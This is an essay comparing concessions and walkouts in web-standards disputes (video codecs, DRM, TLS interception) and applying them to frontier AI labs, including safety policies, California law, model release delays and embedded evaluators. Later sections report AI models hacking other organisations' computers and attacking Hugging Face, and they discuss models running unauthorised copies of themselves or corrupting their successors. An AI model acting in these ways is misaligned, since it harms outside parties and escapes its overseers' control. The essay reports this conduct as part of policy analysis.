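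Each side accepted a format it had opposed, which comes close to what the IETF's guide calls horse-trading. But the compromise guaranteed that any two browsers that followed the standard would have a format in common. Mozilla could hardly have accepted the compromise without Cisco's module or something similar. Mozilla's earlier concession may therefore have helped secure a place for VP8, the free format, although Google would have fought for it anyway.

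### The free alternative

In 2015 several large companies, including Google, Mozilla, Cisco, Amazon and Netflix, founded the Alliance for Open Media to develop a new royalty-free video format. Apple joined later. The Alliance says in *The Alliance for Open Media Statement* that it wanted to escape the high royalties and uncertain licensing terms of existing formats. It introduced its first format, AV1, in 2018.

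Mozilla had been developing a royalty-free format called Daala, and some of Daala's techniques went into AV1. Cisco was also contributing to Daala when it offered Mozilla the H.264 module, so accepting a patented format didn't prevent Mozilla from working on a free one. But Mozilla could have paid engineers to do that work while still refusing H.264. Accepting H.264 didn't save Mozilla's mobile plans either, since it gave up its own phone operating system a few years later.

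Google had stronger reasons to want AV1. It owned YouTube and Chrome, and it had bought the company that developed VP8, then developed VP9 itself as the successor. In *What Is AV1?*, Ozer (2016) described AV1 as a replacement for VP9 and expected the Alliance's backing to be a significant advantage. That backing matters because Google's interest alone hadn't been enough for WebM, which Google had promoted for years without displacing H.264. AV1 also had the support of Netflix and Amazon, which stream a lot of video, and of companies that make the chips to play it.

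Something like AV1 would therefore probably exist even if Mozilla had never joined the Alliance, though perhaps without some of Daala's techniques. Conceding may have helped Mozilla keep Firefox's users and its relationship with Cisco, but there is little evidence that either helped it join. The stronger argument for conceding is that Mozilla's refusal had stopped achieving anything, so ending it did very little harm to the campaign for free formats.

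By December 2025 AV1 accounted for about 30% of on-demand viewing on Netflix, and the company expected it to overtake H.264 soon, according to Streaming Media Blog's *Netflix Says AV1 Codec Now Powers 30% of Netflix VOD Streaming* (2025). Netflix said that AV1 used a third less bandwidth than H.264 and caused 45% fewer interruptions. Rethink Research was less impressed, noting that AV1 had taken seven years to reach less than a third of streams at a company that helped found the Alliance for Open Media. The 30% covers Netflix alone, so AV1's share of all streaming could be much higher or lower. In 2026 the Alliance released a successor, AV2.

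The Alliance has had more trouble keeping AV1 free. Its members can waive royalties on their own patents, but not on anyone else's. In March 2026 Dolby sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, over its use of AV1 and of HEVC, H.264's patented successor. Dolby had made no promises about AV1, according to Access Advance (2026), which manages a pool of patents that includes Dolby's. Sisvel runs a second pool that covers AV1, and Nokia has also claimed rights over AV1.

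Dolby wants damages and a court order to stop Snap from infringing its patents. It also wants a ruling that Dolby does not have to license them on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, according to TechSpot's *Dolby sues Snap over video compression patent claims*. That could leave Snap worse off than if it had used only a conventional patented format, whose owners have often promised such terms. Snap is a member of the Alliance, which had advertised a programme to defend AV1's users against patent claims, but Streaming Learning Center's *When There's No FRAND* says the programme has disappeared.

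michael7924 (2026), in *VDP Pool Faces First Challenge as Snap Sues Dolby, Access Advance*, reports that Snap has responded with lawsuits in Britain. In August Access Advance began exploring another patent pool, this time for devices and software that use AV1 or AV2. Even if Dolby loses, the dispute may discourage smaller companies. WebRTC.ventures' *Should You Still Consider AV1 Codec in Your WebRTC Architecture* (2026) advises developers of video calls on how to make their software prefer other formats while the case continues.

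### Banks look for a way to read their own traffic

Many banks record encrypted traffic inside their own networks and decrypt it to look for fraud, malware and technical faults. Older versions of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, made this easy because two computers could agree on a session's secret using the server's long-term RSA key. A monitoring device or a thief with a copy of that key could then read every such session, including ones recorded months earlier.

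TLS 1.3 removed this option. Both computers create temporary keys for each session and then delete them, so someone who later steals the server's long-term key still can't read old traffic. Engineers call this property forward secrecy.

In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy wrote to the IETF's TLS group on behalf of BITS, a division of an American financial trade association with about 100 large members. He asked it to delay TLS 1.3 until it included a workable way to monitor traffic. He explained that the law required financial firms to keep some employees' messages in readable form, and that the alternatives were expensive, slow or unreliable. The cryptographer Kenny Paterson (2016) said no, because "We're trying to build a more secure internet." He added that the RSA method had disappeared from the text about a dozen drafts earlier. Asking so late made the banks' request much harder to grant.

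Some participants then suggested a less obvious method, in which a server would use the same Diffie–Hellman key for every session, instead of a temporary one, and give the monitoring devices a copy. The connection would look like ordinary TLS 1.3 to a customer's browser. The EFF objected that public websites might start using this method too, on purpose or by accident. The IETF discussed it at length and declined to standardise it. Stephen Farrell, another participant, wrote that the proposals had failed to win consensus because they were insecure.

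The banks' supporters took the idea to ETSI, the European institute whose engineers had once designed a weakened phone cipher to satisfy export rules. In October 2018 ETSI published the variant as "Enterprise TLS" and advertised it as "created by industry, for industry" (ETSI, 2018). That December the IETF's security directors sent a complaint, objecting most strongly to the name because people might think the variant was as secure as the original (IETF, 2018). ETSI defended the design but renamed it Enterprise Transport Security (ETS) (ETSI, 2019).

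*A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (2020) found some of the criticism misdirected. In ETSI's design, a customer's connection has forward secrecy and ends at the edge of the bank's network. Only the traffic inside the network uses the reusable key. The survey also reports that ETSI asked NIST, the American standards agency, to delay its TLS guidance so that the guidance could include ETS, but NIST refused.

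Nobody seems to have published a count of the firms that use ETS. Counting them would be difficult because ETS runs inside private networks. ETSI also sometimes lets servers omit the marker that identifies ETS, as Popov (2018) of Microsoft pointed out.

The indirect evidence suggests that few large banks adopted ETS. JPMorgan Chase and U.S. Bank worked with NIST on ways to monitor traffic under TLS 1.3. The project's draft guide, *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Souppaya, Barker and colleagues, 2024), ruled out any solution that required an alternative standard. It described firms as still choosing between the older TLS 1.2 and some other way to read their traffic. Staff from both banks also co-wrote the final guide (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2025). If ETS had met the banks' needs, they would have had little reason to spend years on this project.

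But one method in the draft guide is very similar to ETS. A firm reuses a Diffie–Hellman key, for a limited time or indefinitely, and shares it with its monitoring devices. The IETF could never stop a bank from doing this on its own servers, but its refusal kept the method out of the standard everyone else uses, which was what the critics had cared about most.

In June 2026 ETSI published *Quantum-Safe Enterprise Transport Security (QSETS)*, a version of its protocol designed to withstand quantum computers, so there is presumably still some demand for it. The IETF has continued to move away from the RSA method the banks prefer. *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in (D)TLS 1.2* (Aviram, 2025), a draft from its TLS group, would retire that method even in TLS 1.2. Since January 2026 the IETF has also required new protocols that use TLS to support version 1.3 (Salz and Aviram, 2026, *New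 Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3*).

### Threatening to leave and actually leaving

| Who went elsewhere | What they controlled | What they still lacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser makers, 2004 | The programs that display web pages | At first, most of the users | The W3C ceded HTML after 15 years |
| Alliance for Open Media, 2015 | Browsers, chips and large streaming services | Other companies' patents | Wide use, but disputed royalties |
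| Banks, 2018 | Their own networks | Browsers and the TLS name | A published variant with little visible use |

Leaving worked best for people who could put their standard into use without permission from those they left. The number of organisations on each side mattered much less. The browser makers lost the vote in 2004, yet leaving worked better for them than for BITS, which had about 100 companies behind it in 2016.

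The browser makers and the banks gained little from the possibility that they might leave. The W3C's members voted down the browser makers' proposal even though those members needed browsers to support their own formats, apparently because they thought browsers would soon matter less. The banks had almost no leverage at the IETF, because browser makers and public websites could adopt TLS 1.3 without them. A threat can also fail because it isn't carried out. Mozilla held out against H.264 partly in the hope that Google would keep its promise to drop the format, and was left almost alone when Google didn't.

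The browser makers' threat to leave was much more effective after they had left once. By 2018 everyone at the W3C knew that the browser makers could maintain a standard without the W3C, because they had been doing so for years, and their objection was enough to stop the W3C's new DOM standard. But they first had to keep their own project going for five years while the W3C was still developing XHTML2.

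## What separates the cases where staying paid from those where it did not?

The browser makers had power over HTML because they could leave. But GNOME got what it wanted from work on Microsoft's format without threatening anyone, while the countries that voted on that format gained little despite having plenty of power. The table below compares these cases with the others, in roughly chronological order. The norm in each row is the one the actor wanted to protect or, in the banks' case, relax.

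| Actor | Move | What it held that others needed | What it got in return | What became of the norm | When the cost appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF, 1995 | Refusal of weak encryption | Nothing the US government needed | Nothing | Held, and reaffirmed in 2015 | Hardly any cost |
| Netscape, 1995 | Concession: weak encryption abroad | A popular browser, which the government could do without | Foreign sales | Strong encryption won in 2000 | 1995, then again in 2015 |
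| Lotus, 1996 | Concession: 24 key bits for the NSA | Little | 64-bit keys abroad, at once | As above | 1997, in Sweden |
| Phone engineers, 1990s | Secret concession on ciphers | Little | Equipment they could export | Failed without users knowing | 2003 and 2021 |
| Browser makers, 2004 | Exit from one W3C project | The programs that display web pages | Control of HTML, by 2019 | HTML stayed compatible with old pages | At once, in years of parallel work |
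| GNOME, 2007 | Took a seat without endorsing OOXML | Useful expertise | Clearer documentation, as the work went on | ODF survived | Within months, in criticism |
| Massachusetts, 2007 | Concession: accepted OOXML | A large customer's business | A published specification | ODF stayed, but as one choice of two | At once, in lost pressure |
| National bodies, 2008 | Concession after a refusal | Votes, until they cast them | A Strict version on paper | Office kept the old version as its default | 2010 |
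| Norwegian experts, 2008 | Exit after defeat | Nothing the staff had to heed | Nothing | Norway's yes vote stood | At once, in lost influence |
| Mozilla, 2012 | Concession on H.264 after a refusal | Users whom websites could reach through Flash | Decoders already in phones, then Cisco's module | Free formats survived beside H.264 | Mostly earlier, during the refusal |
| Mozilla, 2014 | Concession on DRM | Users who could switch browsers | Films, in a sandbox of its own design | DRM became a normal browser feature | At once for people who modify Firefox |
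| Alliance for Open Media, 2015 | A rival video format | Browsers, chips and streaming services | AV1 | Free video spread, but patent holders contest it | 2026, in lawsuits |
| EFF, 2017 | Exit after its offer failed | Nothing | No covenant | DRM became a W3C standard | At once, in lost influence |
| Banks, 2018 | Exit to ETSI | Only their own networks | A published variant of TLS | The IETF's norm held | At once, in little visible use |

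Five explanations for the differences seem plausible. An actor might do well because it controlled something indispensable, got a specific return in writing before it conceded, could undo the concession, had a workable outside alternative, or could detect and punish a broken promise. Control of something indispensable and an outside alternative fit the cases best, though they explain different things.

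### Power that outlasts the deal

Four of the fourteen actors held something others clearly needed: the browser makers, Massachusetts, the national bodies and the Alliance for Open Media. All four gained something, while the EFF and the Norwegian experts gained nothing. But the IETF and GNOME also did well without holding anything indispensable. The IETF wanted nothing from the US government, so it didn't need to bargain. GNOME wanted clearer documentation and got it issue by issue as the work went on.

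The national bodies had power and still did poorly, because Microsoft stopped needing them once they had voted. Massachusetts likewise lost most of its leverage when it put OOXML on its list. The browser makers kept their power because people went on needing browsers. So control of something indispensable helps if it lasts after the actor has made its concession. An actor without lasting power does better to ask for a return that arrives immediately.

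The same distinction accounts for most of the broken promises, which were usually easy to notice. In January 2011 Google announced that Chrome would drop H.264 within a couple of months. Fourteen months later it hadn't, and Adobe hadn't kept its own promise to support Google's free format in Flash, as Eich complained when Mozilla gave way. Anyone could check this by opening a browser, but Mozilla had nothing to withhold from either company. Lotus couldn't even check whether the key to its customers' messages was being misused. When Swedish reporters asked in 1997 which American authorities held the key, and under what rules, the company could say only that it was confident they would not misuse it, according to the article Metzger circulated.

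The browser makers could do both. Under their 2019 agreement with the W3C, either side may end the arrangement if they can't settle a disagreement and somebody publishes a rival version. The browser makers had managed without the W3C before, so it had reason to take that clause seriously.

Cisco is an exception, because Mozilla had no obvious way to punish it for backing out of its promise not to pass on the licence fees for its H.264 module. Almost a year after making the promise, Cisco reported that the module was part of Firefox. Cisco wanted browsers to be able to communicate with the millions of devices that already used H.264, and a promise doesn't need much enforcement if the company that made it gains by keeping it. In the other cases, a participant could punish a broken promise because the other side still needed it, so the ability to punish isn't really a separate explanation.

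### Written terms and ways back

People who stayed mostly got the benefits that had been written down and tended not to get those they had only hoped for. Lotus got its 64-bit keys, and the browser makers got the W3C's promise to stop publishing its own HTML. But Mozilla never got much influence over DRM, and Office never made Strict its default. The EFF said in its 2017 resignation letter that the W3C's leaders had answered the EFF's detailed covenant with, among other things, a discussion group that could not bind anyone and would report long after the DRM standard was finished.

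Two cases don't fit this explanation. The export rules set out exactly what the phone engineers could sell, and they sold it, but the people who used the phones were left with ciphers that an attacker could break. Written terms help an actor get what it bargained for, but they can't make a bad bargain worthwhile. GNOME, on the other hand, did well with no written promise at all.

Reversibility explains even less, because almost every concession in the table looked reversible, at least on paper, and hardly any actor reversed one. Ray Ozzie called the Lotus arrangement short-term, but it continued for years afterward. The old encryption modes even kept spreading after the law changed. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues found in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that the most common weak prime on the web had entered the Apache web server in 2005, five years after the government dropped the rule that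 had created a demand for it. By 2015, about 564,000 servers with trusted certificates were using it.

The weak phone cipher GEA-1 also outlasted the deadline for removing it. *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (Ruhr-Universität Bochum, 2021) reports that the researchers who broke the cipher thought it was no longer a serious threat to users, because most traffic had moved to newer networks and had another layer of encryption.

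How far a concession spreads seems to matter more than whether its maker can formally withdraw it. In a 1996 message defending the deal, Lotus engineer Charlie Kaufman pointed out that the company could have saved money by selling its export version everywhere, but kept a stronger version for North America. Netscape also had a strong American version but couldn't offer it for download, so 99% of the public had the weak one, Metzger claimed on a security mailing list in August 1995. That figure was probably a guess, but a concession to foreign sales may have left most Americans with weak encryption as well.

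### Somewhere else to go

Having an outside alternative explains the table's column on norms much better than it explains who won each dispute. The EFF could turn to the courts and Congress, and the Norwegian experts had ODF, but both lost. The norm survived, though sometimes among a minority of users, in the disputes over encryption, where strong products were available from foreign programmers, over documents, which could use ODF, and over web video, where sites could use free formats. Mozilla had no comparable alternative to DRM because the studios would not accept watermarking, and phone users had none because they didn't know they needed one.

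Critics said that by making the best of a bad rule, Lotus had reduced the incentive to reform it. In 1996, Kaufman granted that this might be true, but argued that refusing a permitted improvement would not help the reformers, because officials could have replied that there was no reason to allow stronger encryption when companies weren't using the strongest they were already allowed.

This is a good argument, but it depends on there being other sources of strong encryption. Foreign companies and free software kept up the commercial pressure on the government whatever Lotus did, so one company's concession could do only limited damage. If Lotus had been one of the few sources, its decision to accept the rule would have removed much of the pressure to change it.

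### How much fourteen cases can show

Fourteen overstates the number of independent cases, because the decisions come from about six disputes and the table lists Mozilla as an actor in four of them. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so even fourteen unrelated cases could not cleanly separate their effects. The patterns above are reasonable readings of a small record, and two or three more cases might overturn them.

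The cases are also famous, which means that somebody fought in public. An engineer who quietly drops an objection in exchange for a better clause and is later glad of it leaves little for historians to find, as does one who stays quiet and regrets it. The EFF wrote that many W3C members' representatives had privately called the DRM standard a terrible idea and wished their employers were on the other side. People like them probably make most of the concessions in any standards body, but the table includes none of them.

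Hindsight makes the conditions look clearer than they were. Many of those who outvoted the browser makers in 2004 thought the browser was finished as a technology. If they had been right, the browser makers would have had nothing indispensable, and their exit would look as futile as Norway's. An actor deciding whether to concede has to guess what others will need in five years.

The verdicts on Mozilla and Lotus depend heavily on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observed, so confidence in them should be low. Firefox lost users after accepting DRM, for example, but we can't compare that with what would have happened if it had refused. The cases where an actor got nothing, or got a document that others then ignored, are easier to judge.

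### From web standards to AI

Some differences between standards and AI make conceding look worse for a developer. Engineers repaired most of the harm in the table once they found it, but that may not be possible after an AI catastrophe. Another worry is that companies that concede tend to benefit long before anyone sees the harm. The weak modes that Netscape's generation created did not become a public emergency until 2015.

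Membership of a standards body also does little harm in itself. The EFF's seat at the W3C didn't make DRM technically stronger, and the IETF's existence didn't shorten anyone's encryption keys. A frontier developer has to build more capable AI to keep its place, so it may bring the danger closer before it concedes anything. A member of a standards body has to judge whether a particular concession is worth making, while a developer also has to show that its presence is worth speeding up AI development.

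Broken promises are also harder to detect in AI. Anyone could see that Chrome still played H.264, but outsiders can't examine a rival's unreleased model unless the company lets them. Many of the returns a developer hopes for, such as influence on future laws or on rivals' habits, are more like the influence Mozilla hoped to have on DRM than like Lotus's 64-bit keys.

Other differences favour staying. An AI company builds the product itself, so it can add a safeguard without winning a vote, as Mozilla did when it designed its sandbox. The countries that wanted Office to use Strict could not do this because Microsoft built Office. But a safeguard that only its maker has checked is worth less than it seems. In an earlier letter to the W3C, the EFF argued that the sandbox would protect privacy only if outsiders could keep testing it without risking legal action. Researchers later found identifiers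 leaking through Firefox on Android, which gave this argument considerable support.

There are also few frontier AI companies. In 2019 the W3C, which had hundreds of members, stopped publishing its own HTML standard and left the language to a group run by four browser makers. A similarly small group of AI developers could change how the whole industry behaves, since an agreement would need few signatures and they would have few rivals to watch. But the browser makers prevailed because all four agreed. In 2014 Mozilla had to decide alone whether to accept DRM, after its largest competitors had accepted it, and had almost no power over the outcome.

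A single AI developer is usually in the weaker of these positions, because customers and governments that need a frontier model can often get a similar one from a competitor. A developer therefore gains much more from a refusal that other frontier companies will join than from refusing alone. Concessions are also more dangerous when there are so few companies, because fewer others are left to keep a norm going when one gives it up. While ODF could survive losing Massachusetts as its champion, a testing practice that only three companies follow might not survive if one of them dropped it.

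### Why Mozilla is a closer match than the EFF

The EFF had arguments, lawyers and a vote, but it didn't make a browser, so it couldn't protect anybody's privacy by changing its own product, and nobody lost access to anything when it resigned. It also gave up little by leaving, since it could keep its principles, its supporters and its lawsuit. Cory Doctorow told Gizmodo that the group saw no use in spending donors' money and its limited time on a process in which it thought the other side had not acted in good faith. The EFF's experience is useful to advocacy groups and outside experts who advise on AI, but a company that stops developing frontier AI gives up much more.

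Mozilla's influence came from people using Firefox. Eich wrote in 2012 that without users, "our ability to affect the evolution of open standards goes to zero". Safety-focused developers give a very similar reason for staying at the frontier. Mozilla had to put each concession into its own product, which made it directly responsible for the result. It also had trouble separating its mission from its market position. Its chair, Baker (2012), argued in *Video, User Experience and Our Mission* that giving people a great experience was itself one of Mozilla's values. On that view, supporting H.264 served one part of the mission but worked against another. The argument is reasonable, but a company can easily use it to treat whatever keeps its customers as part of its purpose.

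Eich did set limits, writing that Mozilla would not charge for Firefox, burden people who redistributed its code with royalties, or abuse its users for any end. Mozilla kept to the wording of its promise about royalties. But two years later, people who changed the sandbox in their own versions of Firefox lost access to protected films, which reduced the freedom the promise was meant to protect.

Zizzle, a reader of Eich's post, asked how long it would be before Mozilla accepted Hollywood's DRM. Zizzle wrote that other browser makers had now learned that they only needed to agree among themselves and Mozilla would eventually give in. Mozilla accepted DRM just over two years later. The prediction doesn't prove that one concession caused the next, since Firefox would have faced the same pressure from the same competitors anyway. But it does describe how a concession made in the effectiveness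 trap can damage a norm, because the other parties learn from it what to expect from the next refusal.

The comparison with Mozilla fails in an important way because a frontier AI developer sometimes has to decide before its rivals do. Mozilla accepted H.264 and DRM after its rivals already had them, when refusing could no longer keep either off the web. A developer that decides first has a better chance than Mozilla had of influencing its rivals by refusing, and a weaker claim that the harm would have happened anyway.

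## What has a place at the frontier won?

Anthropic's leaders believe the company has often acted first and led its rivals to follow. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine things Anthropic had done that he found hard to reconcile with its mission. Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a real cost to the company.

Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic helped pass SB 53, California's AI safety law, put strict biological safeguards on its models and delayed the release of its powerful Mythos models. It clashed with the defence department, supported export controls and refused to sell to companies based in China. It also published long reports on its models' risks and contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and Amodei wrote an essay on AI policy. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions involved sacrifices, but thinks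 that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to make them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

A decision that requires sacrifice is good evidence that a company means what it says. But it helps the case for staying only if it reduced the danger and wouldn't have happened without Anthropic. Some of the nine decisions do little for that case so far. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls, so Anthropic's example hasn't been enough to keep its largest rival behind them. The stock contribution may pay for good work, but it is too recent to have had much effect. The better candidates are the spread of safety policies, the California law, the company's restraint with its own models, and the access it has given to outside evaluators.

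### Safety policies spread from company to company

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic would pause if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish similar policies. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set in advance.

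METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has compared these policies in successive editions of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By March 2025, it had counted twelve companies with such a policy. Most of the policies included dangerous capabilities to test for, protection against theft of the model, safeguards on its use, and conditions for halting.

The shared design of the companies' safety policies is better evidence that others copied Anthropic than the fact that Anthropic's policy came first. A company could have built its policy around a fixed budget or a standard list of tests, but one after another they tied safeguards to capability thresholds. Google DeepMind also acknowledged that a wider discussion of "responsible capability scaling" had informed its framework.

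That phrase, however, came from the British government, which had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its own summit in November 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, had been working on the idea with several developers before Anthropic published anything. Nine of the twelve policies appeared only after the Seoul summit, where governments had got companies to agree to a deadline. METR and the British government would have asked for something similar without Anthropic, but its working example probably brought the policies forward by some months and made them more specific.

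There is no comparable evidence for the hiring mechanism that Amodei describes, in which people who join Anthropic tell the companies they turned down that a particular safety practice attracted them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but worries that applicants may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Rivals would then get a false impression of what recruits care about. The effect might still be good but would be fragile.

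It is also unclear how much the policies changed what companies did. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a September 2026 *New York Times* report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings some months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. OpenAI had had a policy for more than two years when the report appeared. In the third version of its RSP, Anthropic itself abandoned its unilateral promise to stop. The practice of publishing a policy spread most reliably, and it at least gives employees and journalists something to hold a company to.

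### Two California bills

In 2024 the California legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have made developers of the most expensive models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and the state could have sued those that didn't. In July Anthropic wrote to Wiener that it would support the bill if he amended it. The company wanted the state to punish companies for disasters instead of policing their precautions beforehand, and wanted Wiener to drop a proposed new agency. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so companies should be free to experiment but answer for the results.

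In August legislators removed the agency from the bill and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he said Anthropic wasn't certain of this. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in September.

Anthropic's letters clearly changed the bill's text. Whether they improved it depends partly on the kind of disaster being considered. The threat of a later lawsuit gives a company a reason to prevent an accident it would survive, but does little to deter one that would destroy both the company and the court. Anthropic also got the changes without firmly promising its support in return, and its lukewarm second letter gave Newsom little reason to sign.

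Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, drawing on a report by an expert panel Newsom had set up after the veto. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September, shortly before the final vote, and Newsom signed it.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
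| Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | A share of the cost of the model's computing power | $1 million per violation |

The law thus turned the practice of publishing a safety policy into a legal duty, and a large developer can now be fined for breaking its own policy. But each company still writes its own policy, and the state sets no minimum standard for the safeguards in it. The duty of care also disappeared, although in 2024 Anthropic had proposed holding developers responsible for results instead of supervising them more closely.

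Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 when AI regulation was very unpopular, that it argued for a stronger bill, and that it was "not the limiting factor". That may be true, but outsiders can't easily check what a company said in private meetings. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it pointed out that the requirements would formalise what it and other frontier companies already did. So complying required little change, although Anthropic may have lost some goodwill in Washington by supporting the bill publicly.

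The veto, the panel and Wiener's persistence would probably have produced some transparency law anyway. Anthropic most plausibly helped by making it harder for other companies to argue that the bill was unworkable, since one of the companies it covered was asking for it. That was a real gain, but the federal bill Anthropic drafted in 2026 would have put some of it at risk by overriding state laws. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas.

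### Holding back a model

Anthropic's biggest sacrifice for safety was delaying the general release of models that were unusually good at breaking into computer systems. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said that the company first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime it gave access only to a few partner organisations that defend computer systems. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote.

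The delay gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had the same tool. The length of that head start depends on how soon another company would have caught up. In October, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. If no other company had reached that level sooner, defenders had about four months of privileged access and another four in which the public version had safeguards.

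The delay looks like a large benefit compared with releasing Mythos in February, but the benefit is much harder to see compared with a world in which Anthropic had never built it. Defenders needed a head start partly because Anthropic had built such a powerful hacking tool so early, and a slower company would have had no such model to hold back. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic handles a dangerous model more carefully than it had to, but it can't justify being the first to build one.

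Delaying a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model itself. Anthropic's researchers could use Mythos during the four months when customers couldn't. By mid-July the company's most capable model was an unreleased one that outsiders know only as "Model 2". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, when a model pursuing its own goals could start running unauthorised copies of itself or try to corrupt its successor.

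The biological safeguards are a different kind of sacrifice because their cost to Anthropic is ongoing. Amodei says the company introduced them after trials gave worrying results about how much its models could help someone make a weapon, and that it has since blocked possible attempts to make one. In a January 2026 essay, he put the cost of the filters at close to 5% of the cost of running some models. The filters also turn away legitimate users. Amodei says biologists joke about how strict they are, and that rivals sometimes use this in sales pitches against Anthropic.

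This last detail is a problem for the race to the top, because market pressure here rewards the rival that doesn't match Anthropic. OpenAI switched on similar protections in July 2025, two months after Anthropic, but it had already said it expected its models to reach the level at which its own policy required them. If one company's filters are looser than the rest, anyone planning an attack can use that company's model. Anthropic's strictness reduces the harm people can do with Claude, but it reduces total harm only to the extent that the alternatives are less capable or just as well guarded.

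### Slowing down training

Restraint in development would slow the race more than restraint in sales. According to Zarkesh, the training run that Anthropic has postponed was for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Amodei describes the company's recent voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time, so for now it can reverse them without breaking a promise.

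Postponing a training run also gains less time than the length of the delay, because the company's stock of chips keeps growing while it waits. In Gan's model, if all frontier developers halved the share of computing power they used for capability research, the takeoff would take 22.1 months instead of 18. A single company that slows down has less effect because its rivals carry on.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, after a series of incidents in which their models misbehaved. Each company was responding to its own incidents, so neither needed the other's example. Cotra, who studies AI risk, also doubts that such slowdowns can be meaningfully verified yet, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that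 an outsider could prove false. Without a way to check a company's promise to slow down, rivals have little reason to rely on it when deciding whether to do the same.

### Evaluators inside the building

Anthropic's strongest evidence of influence comes from its attempt to solve that problem. In September 2026 Amodei committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators with employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by pledging the same. A rival had copied a specific practice at once and in public, as the race to the top predicts.

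OpenAI then delivered something weaker. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, training records and researchers. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which seems a lot like contract work to Mowshowitz. He welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but says they don't meet Altman's pledge.

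Some outside scrutiny would have come without Anthropic's pledge. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all taken part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies, which became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The summer's incidents strengthened the case for scrutiny that starts earlier in development and goes deeper. Apollo argues that testing finished models could not have caught one incident, in which a model attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Anthropic can reasonably claim credit for the standard of employee-like access, and for getting OpenAI to endorse that standard sooner than OpenAI otherwise might have.

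Anthropic has gone further in practice by giving six METR staff equipment, desks and the use of internal tools in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the six can publish their conclusions without a company veto, though Anthropic can insist on removing sensitive information.

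Its other large partnership is harder to assess. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the company and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It admitted that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators need to be independent, which includes not owning shares in the company they assess. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has reason to want the models to pass.

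### What the evaluators found

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments since well before it moved in, and its reviews give some idea of what outside scrutiny achieves. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It thought several parts of Anthropic's argument were weak, and would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the company's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research.

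The most important review so far is of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low. Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did turn out to be misaligned. If all three claims were well supported, it wouldn't matter much if one turned out to be wrong.

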